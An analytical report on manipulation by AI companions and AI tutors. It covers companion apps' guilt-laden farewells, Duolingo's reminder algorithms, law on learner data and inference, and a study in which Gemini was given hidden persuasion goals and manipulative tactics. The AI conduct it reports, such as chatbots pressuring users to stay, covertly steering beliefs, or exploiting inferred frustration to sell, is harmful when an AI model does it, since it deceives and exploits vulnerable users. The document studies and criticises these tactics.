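Five of the apps used emotional pressure in 37.4% of their replies, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, while others claimed to need the user or hinted at something interesting still to come. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and sold no premium extras at the time, used none of these tactics. The pressure therefore seems to be a product choice rather than an unavoidable result of using a language model.

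The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. The companion gave either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
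|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues say the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times. The effect is less dramatic than that figure suggests, because people who got an ordinary farewell sent almost no messages. Even the most effective tactic kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. The researchers also told participants to send the goodbye, so nobody had freely decided to leave. In a sample of people who replied to the manipulative messages, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

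The "one more thing" reply is the most worrying because it held people longest without making them more likely to want to quit the app. It worked by making them curious and did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it didn't need a long relationship or a profile of the user. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a talk on the research, adds that curiosity was less likely to keep people who noticed the manipulative intent.

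Later studies have found pressure in other parts of companion apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular apps and found substantial dark patterns in all of them. HiWaifu suggested similar characters whenever the user closed a chat, and Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games. Replika asked new users about their mental health during sign-up, but the researchers didn't test whether it used the answers to choose what to say.

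In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of young adults, AI companions kept asking follow-up questions after a conversation had reached a natural end. One told a student leaving for school to come back that night, after studying, and describe the day. A friend might say the same, so a single message like this is weak evidence of manipulation.

A learning app might get more repeat use from good puzzles than from emotional pressure, such as a tutor that says it misses the student. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

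### Duolingo's memory model

Duolingo combines short language exercises with points, reminders and streaks, which count how many days in a row a person has practised. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, describe how the app estimated when a student would forget a word:

chance of remembering = 2^(−days since last practice / half-life)

A word's half-life is the time it takes for a student's chance of remembering it to fall to 50%. If the half-life is four days, the chance is 71% after two days and 25% after eight. The model estimates the half-life from how often the student has seen the word, got it right and got it wrong. The first version also adjusted for how hard each word was.

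Developers trained the model on students' records to minimise

(actual recall − predicted recall)² + α × (observed half-life − predicted half-life)² + a penalty for large weights

The "observed" half-life is itself an estimate, calculated from a student's recall rate and the time since the last practice. This objective rewards accurate predictions and doesn't include sales or time in the app.

The model replaced a simpler system based on flashcards. As Duolingo's *How we learn how you learn* explains, the old system doubled the half-life after a right answer and halved it after a wrong one. The new model's average error in predicting recall was 13 percentage points, compared with 24 for the old system. But it was poor at predicting which words a student would forget. Its AUC was only 0.54, partly because students remembered most words.

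Duolingo showed students the estimates as strength meters beside each skill. The meters faded when students didn't practise the words. Duolingo tested two changes to the model on randomly assigned students and measured daily retention, the share of students who did an activity one day and did it again the next.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change | New model replaced the flashcard system | Developers removed the adjustment for word difficulty |
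| Students | Just under 1 million | 3.3 million |
| Average prediction error | Fell from 24 to 13 points | Stayed at 13 points |
| Retention, any activity | +0.3% (not significant) | +12.0% |
| Retention, new lessons | +0.3% (not significant) | +1.7% |
| Retention, practice of old material | −7.3% | +9.5% |

A much more accurate model of Duolingo students' memories barely changed how many students came back, while a change that didn't improve accuracy brought back many more. Settles and Meeder think the difficulty adjustment had frustrated students by making some meters fade quickly no matter how much they practised. The return rate was therefore a poor measure of how accurately Duolingo modelled its students' memories.

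The fall in practice in the first experiment may even have helped students learn. Some students had been practising just to keep their meters full, and said the sessions didn't review what they most needed. However, neither experiment tested whether students remembered more.

Duolingo's meters used a learner model to motivate students, but there is little reason to call them manipulative, because they showed an honest estimate of something relevant to the students' goal. Meters that faded too fast gave students a false reason to practise, but this was apparently an error, and Duolingo fixed the cause after students complained.

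### Choosing a reminder

Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo* describes a separate algorithm, introduced around 2019, that chose which reminder to send. Staff had written the reminders, some of which suited only certain people, such as those with a streak. The algorithm was a bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns which ones work best. It counted a reminder as successful if the user then completed a lesson.

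Developers started with about 200 million past reminders. Many people would have done a lesson whatever the app sent, so the developers compared each message only with others sent to the same kind of learner. They found, for example, that "Time for [language]" worked very well for people learning Chinese but usually wasn't the best choice for people learning English.

New messages also worked better than ones a person had just seen, so the algorithm lowered a recent message's score and let the score recover over time, using the forgetting curve from the memory model. Duolingo describes no other link between the two systems. It mentions a person's language, streak and past reminders, but no estimates of what they knew or felt.

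Duolingo has released the reminder data, which record whether each person "converted" within two hours. The technical paper on the algorithm, by Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, reported 0.5% more daily active users and 2% better retention of new users, which again are measures of app use rather than learning. The gains are small, but the existing system was already strong, and 0.5% of a huge user base is a lot of people.

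Like the seller who trains a classifier on purchases, Duolingo didn't need to know why a message worked. If guilt brought people back, the algorithm would send messages that made them feel guilty. In its own account, Duolingo jokes that most people have probably felt a bit guilty after swiping a reminder away. Deconstructor of Fun, a site about the games industry, collected examples that include "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak" and a character complaining that his apprentice is ignoring him.

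The algorithm could choose only from messages that staff had written and tested, which gave the company a chance to reject nasty ones. A language model that wrote a new message for each student would remove this safeguard unless somebody reviewed its output.

### Recruitment and the sale of student data

Some education companies have deliberately looked for emotional weaknesses in prospective students. *For Profit Higher Education*, a 2012 report by the US Senate's education committee, included colleges' internal training documents. The college chain ITT taught recruiters to use a "pain funnel", a series of increasingly personal questions about what was wrong in a prospective student's life. A document from another chain, Vatterott, listed pregnant women, people who had recently divorced and people with low self-esteem among the students to target.

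These recruiters got their information by asking questions, not by using software to read tutoring logs. The documents show that sellers of education wanted this kind of information, but not how many extra students it brought in. An AI tutor with a record of a student's discouragement could supply some of the same information without an interview.

In 2018, researchers at Pearson, an education publisher, presented an experiment on more than 9,000 students at 165 colleges who used its software to learn programming. Some students saw messages encouraging them to keep trying, and the results were mixed. Pearson hadn't told the students about the experiment, which drew criticism when Education Week reported it. But the messages encouraged work on the course, and different colleges got different versions, so the experiment didn't test targeting individuals.

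Regulators have also acted against organisations that made money from student data. In 2023, the FTC said that Edmodo, an online classroom platform, had collected children's data without their parents' consent and used it for advertising. In 2024, the College Board, which runs the SAT, agreed to pay $750,000 after New York's attorney general found that it had unlawfully shared and sold student data. Students gave details such as their grades and intended subjects during exams at school, and the College Board licensed these to colleges and other organisations that wanted to recruit them. Both cases concerned data such as contact details, grades and interests, and neither involved inferred boredom or lists of misconceptions.

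### Whether reminders and streaks are manipulative

The defence of reminders and streaks is that people often fail to do things they sincerely want to do. Someone who decides in January to learn Spanish may not feel like practising in March, and a reminder supports their earlier decision. Settles and Meeder also point out that people remember more when they spread practice over several days instead of cramming. Returning to a language app the next day is therefore partly a way to learn better, while staying longer with a companion app that begs users not to leave has no such benefit.

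This is a good argument for reminding people, but it doesn't prove that the reminder that brings the most people back is the best one for learning. A person can protect a streak with the easiest lesson available, and Duolingo's broadest measure of retention counted posts in its forums. Duolingo could add an outside test, like the exam in the Taipei trial, by comparing how many words people remember a month after different kinds of reminders.

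Whether users can see and refuse the tactic also matters. Phone users can turn notifications off, and Taplytics' *Duolingo sends push notifications to let users know they know they're not* describes a message in which Duolingo offered to send fewer reminders to people who ignored them. Streaks are openly visible, and they still work on people who know why the app uses them. Users can't easily tell that the app chose a particular wording because it worked on similar learners, but Duolingo has at least explained this publicly.

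A design can be open and still put pressure on learners. A long streak encourages the sunk cost fallacy, which Mathur and colleagues list among the biases that dark patterns exploit. People continue because of what they have already put in, even if continuing no longer benefits them. A warning about losing the streak uses that effort to pressure them, whereas a message such as "You have practised for 36 days" gives them credit for it.

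The clearest difference between a reminder and the companion apps' farewells is timing. The apps pressured people who had just said they wanted to leave, and the college recruiters sought out people's pain. A daily reminder usually reaches someone who hasn't yet decided whether to practise. A warning shortly before a streak ends is harder to defend, because it reaches people when they are tired or busy and have little time to think.

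A tutor that detects disengagement could offer a paid upgrade just as a student is about to give up. This would exploit a weakness, even if the student could see the offer and decline it.

On this evidence, most of Duolingo's reminders look defensible, but those that rely on guilt or the fear of losing a streak are more doubtful. They would be easier to defend if Duolingo showed that they helped people learn and let users turn them off without losing ordinary reminders. People should also be able to stop once they have learned what they wanted. Someone who wanted enough Spanish for a holiday may have reached that goal by the end of the trip, but their streak will still end if they don't practise the next day.

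## Restrictions on what may be inferred, kept and used

An offer of paid help to a student who is about to give up is a good test of the rules on learner data, because it can exploit a learner model without saying anything false. Suppose a company sells the same maths tutor to schools and to adults at home. At school, a 12-year-old has an estimated 0.32 probability of having mastered fractions, and an affect detector has just flagged her as frustrated. The app shows her "Stuck again? Premium students get unlimited hints. Ask your parents today!" At home, a man revising for a job application sees "Don't waste six weeks of work" above a button for a €120 annual plan. The company chose that moment because learners with his recent pattern of mistakes and pauses often pay.

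The table shows how the main rules in the European Union, the United States and England would probably treat the two offers.

| Rule | 12-year-old at school | Adult at home |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: manipulation and exploitation | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Allowed unless significant harm is likely |
| EU AI Act: inferring emotions | Banned if the detector uses biometric data | Not banned |
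| EU data protection law | Probably unlawful | Depends on the purposes the company stated, and he can object |
| EU consumer law | Unlawful as worded | Possibly unlawful |
| US federal law | Needs a parent's consent | Unlawful only if unfair or deceptive |
| US state student privacy laws | Unlawful in many states, with exceptions | Do not apply |
| England's standards for AI in education | Breaks the standards, which are not law | Do not apply |

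### The harm threshold in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". The current text is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

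*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* includes an example of manipulation that closely resembles the two offers. In it, an advertiser secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. But this would be illegal under the Act only if it also met the harm condition. The Commission judges harm by its severity, scale and duration, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the people affected are. An unwanted €120 subscription would probably not qualify, although many of them might. A ruinous loan would be a much stronger case.

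The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The Commission says it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, as did the chatbots that exploited users susceptible to manipulation. A company could still fall outside the ban if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken suitable precautions.

A second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It protects the girl better than the first ban, because nobody has to show that the offer impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The harm must still be significant, but the Commission accepts that harm tolerable for adults may be unacceptable for children.

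This ban protects the man only if he has a disability or is in a situation such as extreme poverty or heavy debt. The Commission says loneliness doesn't count. Not understanding compound interest presumably doesn't either, so the ban leaves out the weakness that a learner model records best. He could still rely on the first ban, which isn't limited to particular groups.

These guidelines are not binding. Authorities have to assess each case separately, as the German regulator explains in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

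### Emotion detectors and high-risk systems

The AI Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and "education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. This ban has no harm threshold, but it may not settle the girl's case. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) applies the same limit to the ban.

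Biometric data come from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so a tutor that reads a pupil's face uses them. The Commission also counts the way someone types as biometric data, but not the meaning of what they write. A detector that uses wrong answers and hint requests probably falls outside the ban, while one that relies on response times is harder to classify. European schools may therefore be free to use log-based detectors like MATHia's. The ban doesn't apply at home, even to a tutor with a camera.

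The Act places heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used to "steer the learning process" (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *AI Act Documents*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) conclude that intelligent tutoring systems "should not be classified as high-risk" if they only support learning, although the Act's wording seems to describe adaptive tutors. Language apps that people choose to use at home are also outside the category, unless they lead to a recognised certificate.

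A tutor would be high-risk if teachers used its reports to help decide grades. A company could avoid the extra duties by keeping its tutor out of grading and still collect the same information about students' mistakes.

The duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national systems for checking compliance.

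The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them have applied only since August 2026. Before then, the European Commission noted in a review that countries were still choosing the responsible authorities. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

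### European data protection and consumer law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits the girl's case better. It allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from using it in ways incompatible with those purposes. A school normally decides why it collects pupils' data, and the tutoring company acts on its instructions. If the company uses a pupil's frustration score to sell her an upgrade, it is almost certainly pursuing a purpose of its own.

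The man deals with the company directly, so it could list personalised offers among its purposes from the start. It would still need a legal basis, such as his consent. He can also object to direct marketing, including any profiling for it, and the company must then stop. This right helps only people who realise that the company is profiling them and who object.

Consumer law may protect both of them better than the AI Act. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. A misleading or aggressive practice can break the rules if it is likely to get the average consumer to make a purchase they would not otherwise have made. The directive also bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. "Ask your parents today!" would break that rule whether or not the company had a learner model.

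The average consumer is an awkward standard for judging a message aimed at one person. But the directive uses a different standard if a company could foresee that its practice would affect a clearly identifiable group especially vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or "credulity". A company that scored how easily each learner accepted false claims would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this effect.

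EU law sets tighter limits on online political advertising. Advertisers may target people only with data those people provided themselves and with their explicit consent, and may not target anyone more than a year below voting age. These rules cover advertising, so they might not apply to a history tutor that a ministry has instructed to favour certain conclusions.

### American student privacy law

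In the United States, the girl's protection depends on her age, her state and who gave consent. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets a school share student records with a company that works for it, but the company may use them only for that work. The main penalty is that the school loses federal funding, and families can't sue under the law. A separate federal law requires school districts to notify parents and let them opt out before anyone collects pupils' information for marketing, but it exempts educational products and services, which could include a maths upgrade.

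The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers children under 13. The FTC updated its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies may no longer keep children's personal information indefinitely, and they need separate parental consent to disclose it to other companies unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The disclosure requirement wouldn't affect a company that used the data to advertise its own upgrade.

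An older part of the FTC's policy would help the girl more. It lets schools consent in place of parents, but only for educational use and "for no other commercial purpose". So the company would need her parents' own consent before using her data to sell them things.

The FTC dropped a proposal to restrict the use of notifications to keep children online, and postponed rules written specifically for school technology. It also declined to add inferred data to the definition of personal information, although an inference can still count if the company stores it with details that identify the child.

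COPPA covers only children under 13. *Your AI Tutoring Vendor Is Building a Psych Profile of Every Student*, from CoSN, an association of American school technology leaders, calls the weaker federal protection for ages 13 to 17 a gap.

US state laws provide some protection. Since 2016, California has banned companies from using information gathered through a school service for targeted advertising, or to "amass a profile" of a student for anything other than school purposes. The ban covers students up to the end of high school and applies whether or not anyone is harmed. The law still allows companies to use the data for adaptive learning. Many other states have passed similar laws.

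Some of these laws have exceptions that could matter here. Illinois doesn't count an advertisement as targeted if it is based on a student's current visit and the company doesn't keep records of the student's activity to target later advertisements. A company might argue that this exception covers advertisements based on a frustration score that it calculates, uses and deletes within one session. Washington allows educational recommendations unless a third party has paid to influence them, and no third party pays when a tutoring company recommends its own upgrade.

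None of these student laws protects the man at home. The FTC could act if the offer was deceptive or unfair. An unfair practice must cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, but small losses to many people can count as substantial. If he lives in California, he can ask many companies for the inferences they hold about him, because the state's consumer privacy law treats inferences about a person's abilities and aptitudes as personal information. But the right to opt out of the sale or sharing of his data would not stop the company from using it for its own offers.

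### England's standards and the American school bans

The clearest rules against the girl's offer come from England, where the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) lists standards for AI products in schools and colleges. Under these standards, products should avoid "steering users towards paid options through biased wording or layouts", mixing teaching help with advertisements, prolonging use to increase revenue, and using guilt or fear to motivate students. The company would break these standards even if the girl never bought anything.

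Taken literally, the standards' ban on "manipulative or persuasive strategies" is too broad, because it would rule out giving a student honest reasons to check their work. The examples, such as flattery and unjustified confidence, suggest that the department meant something narrower.

The standards are guidance, not law. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet them. The standards would not help an adult using the app at home, who would have to rely on general consumer and data protection law.

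The standards also require products to collect some of the information that a manipulator would want. Products should watch for signs of distress, including negative emotional language, use late at night and repeated refusals to end a session. They should also report how long each student uses them and how emotionally engaged the student is with them. Chantler-Hicks, in *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress*, reports that the education secretary linked the changes to concerns about self-harm. Missing a suicidal message would be a much worse failure than showing a pupil an advertisement. The standards therefore allow this monitoring, but companies should store as little of the data as possible, restrict access to it and not use it for anything else.

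The bluntest restriction is to ban students from using AI. In September 2026, Education Week reported that New York City had banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. New York's ban would probably stop an AI chatbot from making the offer to a 12-year-old in class. It would also stop her from getting an explanation from a chatbot there, and it would not affect what she used at home. Older tutoring programs can estimate mastery and boredom without generative AI, so student profiling could continue under the ban.

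### Forbidding certain inferences

A school or regulator could instead limit the design of the tutor. Angelina Deniaga and Charles Fadel proposed one set of limits in *Cognitive Security Architecture for Student Learning Data* (2026). They argue that some conclusions about a child should never enter a computer, even a secure one. The table summarises their categories as Fadel gives them in *Some Student Data Should Never Become Digital*.

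| Inference | Status | Longest digital record |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | Permitted | Enrolment plus five years |
| Engagement during sessions | Permitted | 12 to 24 months |
| Learning style | Allowed with conditions | 36 months, with annual review |
| Cognitive difficulties | Restricted | One session, unless there is clinical consent |
| Emotional state | Prohibited | None |
| Personality traits | Prohibited | None |
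| Anxiety or other risk profile | Prohibited | None |

A teacher could still write on paper that a pupil seemed discouraged. Fadel prefers paper because it is hard to search, sell or merge with other records. The pupil may also find it harder to see a private notebook and challenge its contents.

Fadel worries mostly about labels. Teachers may expect less of a nine-year-old for years after a system marks her as "anxiety-prone". He also mentions hackers, and governments that want to influence how children develop. His categories look partly wrong for persuasion, however. He treats learning progress as a minimal risk, but a dishonest lender could use a record that someone ignores compound interest. If enrolment means a child's whole time at school, a record begun at age 5 could last until age 23.

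The proposal also treats learning styles surprisingly favorably. This is the idea that some students learn better from pictures, for example, and others from speech. In 2008, the psychologist Harold Pashler and his colleagues found almost no good evidence that matching lessons to these styles improves learning, so a system would lose little by not classifying students this way.

Banning inferences about students' emotions would hurt tutoring more, because a tutor may teach better if it can tell confusion from frustration. But the harm is probably modest, since current detectors are unreliable and a tutor can respond to three wrong answers in a row without inferring how the student feels.

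CoSN calls this kind of limit "inference governance", meaning rules about what a system may conclude as well as what data it may collect. It suggests that schools ask companies for a complete list of the inferences their systems make. An auditor who compared the list with the company's code and database should find a column called "frustration", but might miss the same score under the name "session engagement", which the proposal permits. A classifier trained on purchases would be even harder to spot, because it could identify discouraged students without a label for discouragement.

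This is also the limit that language models undermine most. Sharmin and colleagues' model labelled confusion in ordinary tutoring messages, and a model can internally represent facts about a user without being asked to. Fadel says systems should block forbidden inferences, and CoSN wants hard constraints built into the design, but nobody can reliably stop a capable model from inferring discouragement from "I'm useless at this". A ban on storing that inference, or on using it to sell something, would be much easier to follow than a ban on making it.

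### Coarser estimates and shorter records

A tutor could store "weak", "middling" or "strong" for each skill instead of an exact probability, with little harm to teaching. Suppose the student from the fractions example ends a session at 0.42, and the tutor stores this as "middling" and starts the next session at 0.50. If she then answers correctly, the tutor's estimate rises to 0.85 instead of 0.80.

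Coarse estimates would not hurt a manipulator much either, because they remove only the smaller advantages. With three equal bands, the dishonest adviser's clients, estimated at 0.79 for one skill and 0.20 for the other, would be labelled "strong" in the first and "weak" in the second. The adviser could still choose the right claim for every client and would keep the whole 21-point gain from the profiles. If the estimates were 0.60 and 0.40, both skills would be labelled "middling" and the adviser would lose the gain, which in that case was only 7 points.

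An auditor could easily check whether a database stores estimates about learners as bands or as exact numbers. But if the company also keeps every answer learners give, it can recalculate the exact numbers. Storing only bands is therefore of little use unless the company also deletes the answers.

Deleting records protects students from anyone who might obtain them later, such as a thief or a company that buys the vendor. CoSN recommends asking how long a company keeps its inferences, as a separate question from how long it keeps the underlying personal data, and what happens to the inferences if the company merges or closes. It also warns that criminals could steal encrypted records now and read them once quantum computers can break today's encryption, which it expects between the late 2020s and mid-2030s. By then, a stolen profile might no longer accurately describe what a former pupil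 knows, but it would still contain embarrassing labels.

Deleting data quickly does not prevent an offer that appears five minutes after a learner's mistake. It might even help a company use an exception like the one in Illinois.

The harm to teaching depends on what the tutor deletes. Losing an individual starting estimate may do little harm, as Chung and colleagues' simulations suggested. But a tutor that deleted everything overnight would lose the accuracy that deep knowledge tracing gains from a longer record of a steady student. It also couldn't schedule vocabulary practice over several weeks, because it would have no record of when the student last saw each word.

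One compromise is to keep a student's band for each skill and the date of last practice for the length of the course, and delete the detailed logs and any emotional scores after each session. Researchers and auditors would lose data they need to find errors and unfair treatment, so a company might keep a small sample of this data from students who agree.

Auditors would have to check backups, suppliers and models trained on the records, as well as the main database. In the Edmodo case, the FTC's order covered models and algorithms the company had built with improperly collected data. A language model could rebuild parts of a deleted profile if the student kept talking to it. Its first estimates might be poor, but asking the student a direct question, such as one about fractions, would soon improve them.

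### Keeping the profile on the learner's device

Bayesian knowledge tracing needs so little computation that it could run on a cheap phone. If each student's profile never left the phone, a thief would have to break into each phone separately, and anyone who bought the company would not get a central file of students' weaknesses.

Deniaga and Fadel recommend a related method called federated learning. Each device improves a copy of the model using its own data, then sends back only the changes. Differential privacy adds random noise to the changes so that they reveal little about any one student. More noise gives better privacy but usually makes the model less accurate, especially for students whose mistakes are unusual.

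These methods protect data from outsiders and the company's staff, but they don't stop the company's app from using the profile on the phone. The app could detect frustration locally and show the upgrade offer without sending anything to a server. The company could even use federated learning to train the program that times the offer.

The same objection applies to homomorphic encryption, another part of the proposal, which lets a server calculate with encrypted data it can't read. The server could still choose a manipulative message as easily as a helpful one. CoSN warns that a company using only one or two of the proposal's five technical protections leaves schools with the remaining risk. But only one of the five, the limits on inference, addresses what the tutor concludes about a student. The other four mainly protect data or let outsiders check calculations privately.

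Local storage also has practical drawbacks. A student who shares a school laptop or loses a phone may lose the profile, and a teacher can't see who needs help unless some information leaves the device. A powerful chatbot usually runs on the company's servers, so the conversation goes there even if the learner model doesn't, and the chatbot can make inferences about the student from it. Auditors could examine the app's code and network traffic, but they would need to repeat the check after updates.

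### Separating teaching from sales

A more direct rule would prevent the company's sales and advertising systems from using tutoring data. The company could not respond to a student failing three fraction problems by sending an offer for the upgrade, but it could still advertise the upgrade on a public page or send everyone the same offer in September.

This separation would hardly affect teaching, because a tutor doesn't need to know who is likely to buy. The company would lose some revenue. In the earlier example of offers timed by a confusion detector, which used invented figures, it would lose one sale in eight. A company that uses those sales to pay for a free version might offer less for free.

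Recommendations that are also sales are harder to write rules for. If a student has finished the free algebra course and the next one costs money, the tutor has a good reason to mention it. The company could allow such offers after fixed events that students can see, such as finishing a course, and forbid offers based on inferred states such as frustration, so that students would know why an offer appeared.

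Separation is easier to check than a ban on inference, because an auditor can trace which data the sales system receives. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the data in it. Deniaga and Fadel suggest these proofs for checking how a tutor personalises lessons. In principle, the same method could show that the program choosing an offer had no access to the learner model. An auditor would still need to check whether the program uses other data that could substitute for the model. For example, session length, time of day and the last page a student viewed may together reveal that the student is struggling.

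Separate databases don't help if the chatbot that teaches the student also sells the upgrade, because it already has her wrong answers and complaints in the conversation and can tailor a sales pitch to them without a stored profile. The rule would have to keep sales out of the tutoring conversation, as the English standard on advertisements does. A separate sales chatbot should also start without a summary of the lesson.

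### Taking engagement out of the objective

A tutor that sells nothing could still manipulate students into staying in the app if developers rewarded it for keeping them there. Developers could instead reward it for students' progress on problems they haven't seen before, or for their scores on a test a month later.

This need not make the tutor dull. The algorithm in the Taipei trial was not rewarded for keeping students busy, and they still worked longer. Delayed tests are a harder problem because they are expensive and provide few results to train on. A tutor trained only on immediate quiz scores might give students answers they soon forget, or avoid difficult material.

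Training the tutor to maximise satisfaction instead of engagement would bring back the danger, because Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned their harmful behaviour from users' ratings, not from time in the app. Developers can still track satisfaction and drop-out to notice when students are unhappy, without training the tutor to improve those numbers.

An auditor should check more than the reward in the training code. If managers test two versions of a tutor and always keep the one that brings more students back, they have made engagement the objective even though it appears nowhere in the code. An auditor could find this in records of the tests and of why managers chose each version. Staff bonuses that depend on daily use would be another warning sign.

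Unlike restrictions on data, limits on what a tutor is rewarded for can work even when the tutor knows a lot about the student. A language model may infer that a student is lonely, but if it isn't rewarded for keeping her online, its training is less likely to teach it to exploit her loneliness. It could still manipulate her if it learned to do so in earlier training, or if it were following a hidden instruction to sell her something.

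### Letting learners inspect and correct the model

An open learner model is a learner model that students can see. Duolingo's strength meters were a simple version. One benefit of openness is that students can notice errors, as the complaints about the meters show.

Showing students the estimates can also help them learn, though the evidence is mixed. In two experiments published in 2017, Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven tested an open learner model with 302 American middle-school students who were learning to solve equations. Students who could see the model learned more in the smaller experiment, but in the larger one they learned more only if they also shared control over which problems came next.

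Letting students correct the model is harder than letting them view it, because a student who could change "weak" to "strong" might skip lessons they needed. A better system would let them challenge the estimate by answering a few new questions. But students usually know more than the program does about their own preferences and feelings. If the program has recorded that a student is bored and she says she is tired, it should accept her answer or delete the entry.

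The GDPR gives people a right to see their personal data and have errors corrected. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, but that candidates can't use the right to correction to change wrong answers. This suggests that students could demand to see much of a learner model and challenge a mistaken record, but could not change their results.

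With an open model, the man at home could see that the company had scored him as likely to buy when discouraged. This would protect him only if he looked at the model and understood it, and the headset study suggests that even then he might be no harder to influence. A young child might need a parent or teacher to read her profile with her, which would give another person access to it.

It is also hard to confirm that the profile a student sees is the one the tutor uses. Bayesian estimates are easy to display, but the internal numbers of deep knowledge tracing would mean nothing to a student. A language model's implicit representation of the user may not appear in the profile, and the model's description of it might be plausible but not match what affects its behaviour. An auditor could correct an entry and see whether the tutor's next lesson changes, but would have to check separately whether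 the sales offers change too.

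## Testing whether a learner model adds to manipulation

Restricting learner data protects people from manipulation only if the data would have made the manipulation more effective. Existing tests measure either how much a system changes people's beliefs or behaviour (efficacy) or how often it uses manipulative tactics (propensity). They don't include a learner model, but researchers could add one without much difficulty.

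### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues measured both efficacy and propensity in nine experiments with 10,101 people. There was one experiment for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). People rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between two funds, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. They then learned more about the topic in one of three ways:

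- Some read cards with short statements that mostly favoured one side.
- Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent information. The researchers call this non-explicit steering.
- Some talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, which the researchers call explicit steering.

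After at least five exchanges with the chatbot, or after reading the cards, people gave their opinion again. They could also donate some of their bonus pay to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen funds or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were made up. The table shows how many people committed money and, among those who had started on the opposite side, how many switched.

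| | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots had the most influence in finance, where the odds of switching were about three times as high as with the cards. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted fund, the odds of moving much further towards it were 3.5 times as high with the hidden goal alone and 4.8 times as high with the added tactics. Finance was also the only subject in which the chatbots significantly increased the number of people who committed money.

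In health, only the chatbot with instructions to manipulate beat the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, while people found the health chatbot repetitive. People in India were more willing than people in the other countries to commit money when the topic was policy or health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A company that tested its tutor only on British students discussing health could therefore misjudge how it would influence Indian students discussing money.

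### Why more tactics did not mean more success

The researchers had a language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. Yet the two were about equally good at getting people to switch sides.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have turned to guilt when someone was already resisting. A chatbot with a hidden goal can also succeed by choosing which true facts to mention, which isn't one of the eight tactics.

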